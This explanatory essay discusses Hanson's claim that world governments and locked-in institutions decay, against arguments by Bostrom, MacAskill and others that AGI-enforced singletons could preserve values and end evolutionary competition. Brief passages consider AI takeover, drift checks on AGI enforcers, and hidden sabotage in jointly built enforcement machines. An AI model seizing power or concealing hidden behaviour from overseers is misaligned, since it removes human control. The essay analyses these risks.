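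Hanson thinks that existing forms of government become less competent and accountable as they grow, so a world government built on them probably wouldn't last long. Earlier, he had instead emphasized the risk that a decayed global institution might persist for a very long time. Futarchy, however, might be able to manage a whole world. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admits that he missed the most worrying possibility, a capable world government with bad goals. If its task were to preserve itself as long as possible and keep its residents happy in the meantime, it might be very effective at stopping rivals while humanity dwindled comfortably towards extinction.

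If futarchy worked that well, it would be a counterexample to Hanson's claim that the structures people use to suppress competition consistently decay. Traders in its prediction markets can profit by spotting a policy that will fail, which gives the government a source of internal criticism. But the markets depend on rules, and one reader asked what would prevent a world government without competitors from corrupting those rules.

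Hanson also fears that cultures are already decaying, without a world government. He calls this cultural drift: a culture's shared norms change in harmful ways because selection is too weak to correct them. Selection still works on firms and recipes, but few cultures now die out because of norms that a whole society shares, such as how many children people should have. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that weak government may have helped in the past by leaving more room for competition between cultures. Stronger government could make drift worse, but it could also reverse drift if people gave it goals that helped their culture survive. Hanson can't think of a more promising solution than futarchy.

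Hanson was still working on the problem in autumn 2026, in posts including *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift* (29 September) and *Skinner, Cattell, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture* (26 October). He begins *Directed Culture Trials* (15 October) by warning that civilizations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find a way for cultures to adapt other than through mass death and fragmentation. If he is right, preventing a world government would not be enough to prevent decay, and people would have to design part of the remedy.

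## The case that a singleton or locked-in values could end selection

No defender of a singleton seems to have replied directly to *Will Design Escape Selection?*, apart from commenters on the blog. The opposing case comes from work written for other purposes, some of it more than fifteen years before the post.

### Bostrom's case against open competition

Hanson fears what would happen if competition stopped. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, worries about what would happen if it didn't.

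In one of his scenarios, ems start paying specialized programs to do parts of their thinking. An em might rent one program to do her accounts, then another to write her letters, and finally one to run her life. More efficient rivals would gradually displace ems that insisted on doing everything themselves. The economy could end up full of highly intelligent systems, with nobody conscious left to benefit. In another scenario the workers stay conscious, but those who spend every hour on dull work outcompete those who still make time for friends and music.

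Bostrom doesn't claim that either outcome is likely, only that nobody has good grounds for ruling them out. The fact that evolution has produced conscious, intelligent creatures so far gives little reason for optimism, because only planets where this happened have anyone to observe it. Those observers would see the same record even if such planets were very rare.

One remedy would be to prevent these ruthlessly efficient minds from arising. Exact copying would stop random mutations, but minds also change as they learn, enhance themselves and combine with others. Besides, some people alive today would happily give up leisure to get ahead. Bostrom therefore prefers to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidizing minds that keep a full mental life. A country that did this alone would lose productivity and have to drop the policy or fall behind its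 rivals. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because nobody could punish it for being inefficient.

"Only" is too strong if an inefficient country can defend itself, since its rivals might then outgrow it but be unable to conquer it. Bostrom recognizes this possibility but still considers it a disaster, because the efficient minds would use up resources that others could have put to better purposes. His case against letting competition continue therefore depends heavily on resources that nobody owns yet, most of which are in space.

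In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) makes this point using Hanson's own model of interstellar colonization. He lists a colonization race that burns up the cosmic commons among the problems a singleton could solve. He also rejects the assumption that a singleton would be as rigid and inefficient as a large human bureaucracy. It might enforce a few background rules so discreetly that its inhabitants hardly noticed it as they pursued their own goals.

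Bostrom wrote that sixteen years before Hanson raised his worry about rot. It addresses the worry but doesn't explain how a singleton would stay flexible. Bostrom also admits that a bad singleton would lack the usual safeguards. When one state adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to places that do better. He suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it for this reason.

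### How an AI could preserve a set of values

Value lock-in means that one set of values controls the future and nothing can displace it. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI might make societies stable for billions of years. In 2021, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called this claim a weak point of his own work. He had only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel to support it, not a detailed technical report, and he had been criticized for it on Hanson's blog.

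Riedel then co-wrote a fuller argument, *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any human work, would make lock-in technically possible, because people could preserve detailed values perfectly and build institutions that competently pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper came out on 29 October 2022, within the period when Hanson probably wrote his post.

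The philosopher William MacAskill retraces the argument in the research group Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a dominant world power that wants to keep a constitution forever:

1. The leaders train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. They store copies of the AGI in several places. Assadi adds that error correction, which uses spare data to find and repair damage, could keep such copies exact.
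3. They give the AGI power. Police and military machines obey the constitution, refer unclear cases to the AGI, and stop anyone from building machines that would not obey.
4. They check for drift. The AGIs that do the daily work keep learning, so their goals might change. From time to time the leaders load the original AGI and have it examine the others, and they can reset any that have drifted.

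MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means. AGIs also don't have to age or die, so power never has to pass to successors with different ideas. A dominant power also has no outside rival to overthrow it.

### Which kinds of decay this would prevent

Exact storage does little to prevent rot, since programs rot even when a computer stores them perfectly. Immortality doesn't help much either, since a legal code can keep getting more tangled under a ruler who never retires.

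Resets are more useful, because if an AGI's thinking had become tangled, a fresh copy would not have that problem. The laws and agencies it had built would still be there, but a large team of fresh copies could draft a new legal code from the original constitution while the old one stayed in force. AGI would make starting again much easier for a government than it is now, though the government would still have to notice that it needed to.

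A singleton could also change less. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that a rule against all change is easy to follow. If systems rot because people keep modifying them, such a state might rot very slowly, but it would then struggle to deal with anything new.

This matters more the more the world around the government changes. The Forethought essay suggests that technology will stop causing upheavals once people have discovered nearly everything there is to discover, and that advanced AI could predict and manage floods and epidemics. Governing a world with no rivals and no new inventions might then be a stable problem of the kind that, in Hanson's view, has let Linux last. But the government would first have to get through the period of fastest technological change with institutions designed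 before that period began.

Mistakes that all copies share are harder to deal with. Suppose ten sites each hold a copy, and each site has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10^20. But suppose the original AGI has a flaw that would make every copy fail at once in some unusual situation, and that situation has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring each year. Over a million years, the chance of failure is about 63%, however many copies there are. Loading the original to check the others would not reveal the flaw, because the original has it too.

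Such a flaw could lie in the constitution rather than the AGI. A rule that protects "persons" might work well until someone builds a kind of mind the drafters never imagined, and then every copy of the AGI might make the same bad decision. Bostrom's doubt about preventing unwanted minds also applies, because a community of learning machines can behave in ways that nobody could predict by examining each machine separately. Finnveden and his colleagues deal well with values that drift slowly, but less well with values that were wrong or incomplete when the leaders stored them.

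A government doesn't need a perfect system at the start, though. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who can hold power for 10 years use the time to secure another 20, then use those to secure another 40, and so on. If they had a 90% chance of getting through each stage, they would have about a 35% chance of lasting through ten stages, or 10,230 years, and a 12% chance of lasting through twenty, or more than 10 million years. If that chance never improved, they would still fail eventually. But if the chance of failure started at 10% and halved at each stage, they would have about an 81% chance of never failing.

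MacAskill expects that after AGI most new beings will be AIs whose preferences someone has chosen. A dictator might then not need secret police, because nobody would want to rebel. This is a possible reason for a regime's risk of ending to fall with age, and it is missing from the studies of old companies and states because none of those states could design its citizens. MacAskill thinks that choosing preferences could also preserve values without a dictatorship, if each generation made sure that the next one shared its moral views. He expects events this century, mostly ones other than extinction or AI takeover, to settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be.

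### Expansion and contact with other civilizations

Hanson expects a world government to ban distant colonies because it couldn't control them. A singleton built on AGI could send each colony a copy of the original AGI, which would check the settlers' machines without waiting decades for an answer from home. According to the Forethought essay, the sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots able to build an industrial base on arrival.

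This would remove much of the motive for a ban if the leaders trusted their copies. A colony cut off for centuries would have to handle surprises alone, and two colonies might interpret the same constitution differently. They would still form a singleton if they agreed closely enough, because Bostrom counts even a set of shared values as a decision-maker if everyone who matters accepts them. The copies would also spread any flaw in the original AGI across the galaxy.

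The singleton might eventually meet another civilization. It would then have a competitor and, by Bostrom's definition, no longer be a singleton. Lukas Finnveden pointed out to Assadi that the problem of avoiding a competitive future recurs at every such meeting. A civilization that had given up efficiency for its values might do badly against one that hadn't.

Still, this selection would be much weaker than the kind Hanson describes among colonists. Each civilization might have only a few neighbours, and it wouldn't leave generations of slightly different offspring for selection to act on. If attack is difficult over such distances, the borders might hardly move. A singleton that lasted until then could have shaped its own region for a billion years without competition.

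### How one power could get so far ahead

Hanson had already argued about this in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts on whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky expected very fast progress once researchers started building human-like AIs, while Hanson expected gradual change, like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades or longer.

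Hanson asked readers to imagine an investor considering UberTool, a company that plans to make tools that help it make better tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. In Hanson's view, a good tool needs thousands of small insights, usually from a large community of builders and users. He also argued that information leaks between competitors, and that farming and industry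 left the winners less dominant than earlier innovations had, mainly because others could copy them more easily.

Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a project's output becomes one of its inputs. A better computer mouse helps a programmer a little, whereas an AI that was better at AI research could immediately start working on its own successor. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea, and didn't see why AIs would have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

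How much a head start matters depends heavily on the shape of growth. If two projects both double their capability every year and one is six months behind, the leader stays about 1.4 times as capable. Now suppose the growth rate itself rises, so that the leader's capability after t years is 1/(10 − t) and the follower's is 1/(10.5 − t). The leader is then 1.5 times as capable after 9 years, 6 times after 9.9 years and 51 times after 9.99 years. Real growth would hit limits before the formula reached infinity, but a modest lead could become overwhelming first. Leaks would shrink the lead. If the follower could copy the leader's methods within two weeks, the leader would be only about 1.4 times as capable after 9.9 years.

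So Hanson's case against a single dominant AI depends on leaks keeping up with improvement. Later events have favoured Yudkowsky on some other points. Hanson had defended Cyc, a project that built an AI's knowledge largely by hand, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges that Yudkowsky was clearly right to dismiss it. But that dispute was about how people would build AI, so it doesn't settle whether one project can leave the others behind.

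A country could also become dominant without such an extreme takeoff. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%. A similar acceleration might take a country that starts at 15%, roughly the position of China or the United States, to 95%. But several countries might speed up at almost the same time, and poor countries can resist rich ones. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons give it far more influence than its economy alone would.

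The commenter on *Will Design Escape Selection?* who warned of doomsday blackmail argued that nuclear weapons are also a reason to want a world government. Several blackmailers with incompatible demands would make the situation even less sustainable. If armed rivals had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of destroying civilization, they would be no more likely to last 10,000 years than a world government with the same yearly risk of collapse. Spreading to other stars might reduce the danger, but people would have to survive long enough to do it. But nuclear weapons also make it very dangerous to impose a world government on a country that has them, so it would probably have to come about by agreement.

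### Three ways to escape an evolutionary future

In what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, competition drives the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Bostrom considers a singleton the only solution, but Assadi gives three conditions that could each prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that would otherwise win. Strong coordination among many powers could do the same without a central ruler. A lasting defensive advantage could let each society ignore its competitors.

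His example of coordination is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers agreed to limit licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the system themselves. States have also cooperated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but giving up a military advantage requires much more trust.

MacAskill's Forethought essay suggests that AGIs could enforce treaties. Each country would have to verify that the other's police and military machines were loyal to the treaty, which would require reading an AGI's goals from its internal workings. An alliance enforced this way could amount to a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even without a world government. By January 2026 MacAskill was writing about international institutions. Forethought's *William MacAskill* lists his article with Rose Hadshar on AGI and world government,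 as well as a proposal for a global convention.

Assadi doubts that verification will be easy. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for a fictional nuclear inspection. The software had to look legitimate but pass fake warheads as real ones. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material in it. If two rivals built an enforcement machine together, each would have to worry that the other had hidden something similar in it.

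Assadi illustrates defensive advantage with hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans, who kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Space might offer similar protection. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles one first could keep it indefinitely. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. Competition could still decide who got the stars, so this escape from selection might come only after a fierce race.

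Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He doesn't offer his own estimates. If the three probabilities were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the lower bound would be their product, 0.21. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. Three equal probabilities would each have to be under about 0.215 to bring the bound below 1%, so one would need to be at least 78% confident of each condition, even supposing that the earlier ones had failed.

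The calculation leaves out the chance that humanity goes extinct or loses control to AI first. If that chance is 20%, Assadi's adjustment reduces the figure from 0.21 to about 0.17 (0.21 × 0.8). But an AI that seized power might become a singleton, so selection could end without people having chosen anything.

The bound also assumes that competition will shape the future if all three conditions fail. Anyone who accepts the argument that patient altruists can compete without changing their goals may doubt this. If they gave competition only a 70% chance of producing an evolutionary future in that case, 0.21 would fall to about 0.15.

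Hanson's argument about rot raises the bound. Assadi notes that a world government could last a million years and still cover only a tiny part of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If there is a 50% chance that a world government forms, but only half of such governments last, the chance of having no lasting world government is 0.75. With the other two figures unchanged, the bound rises to 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.32.
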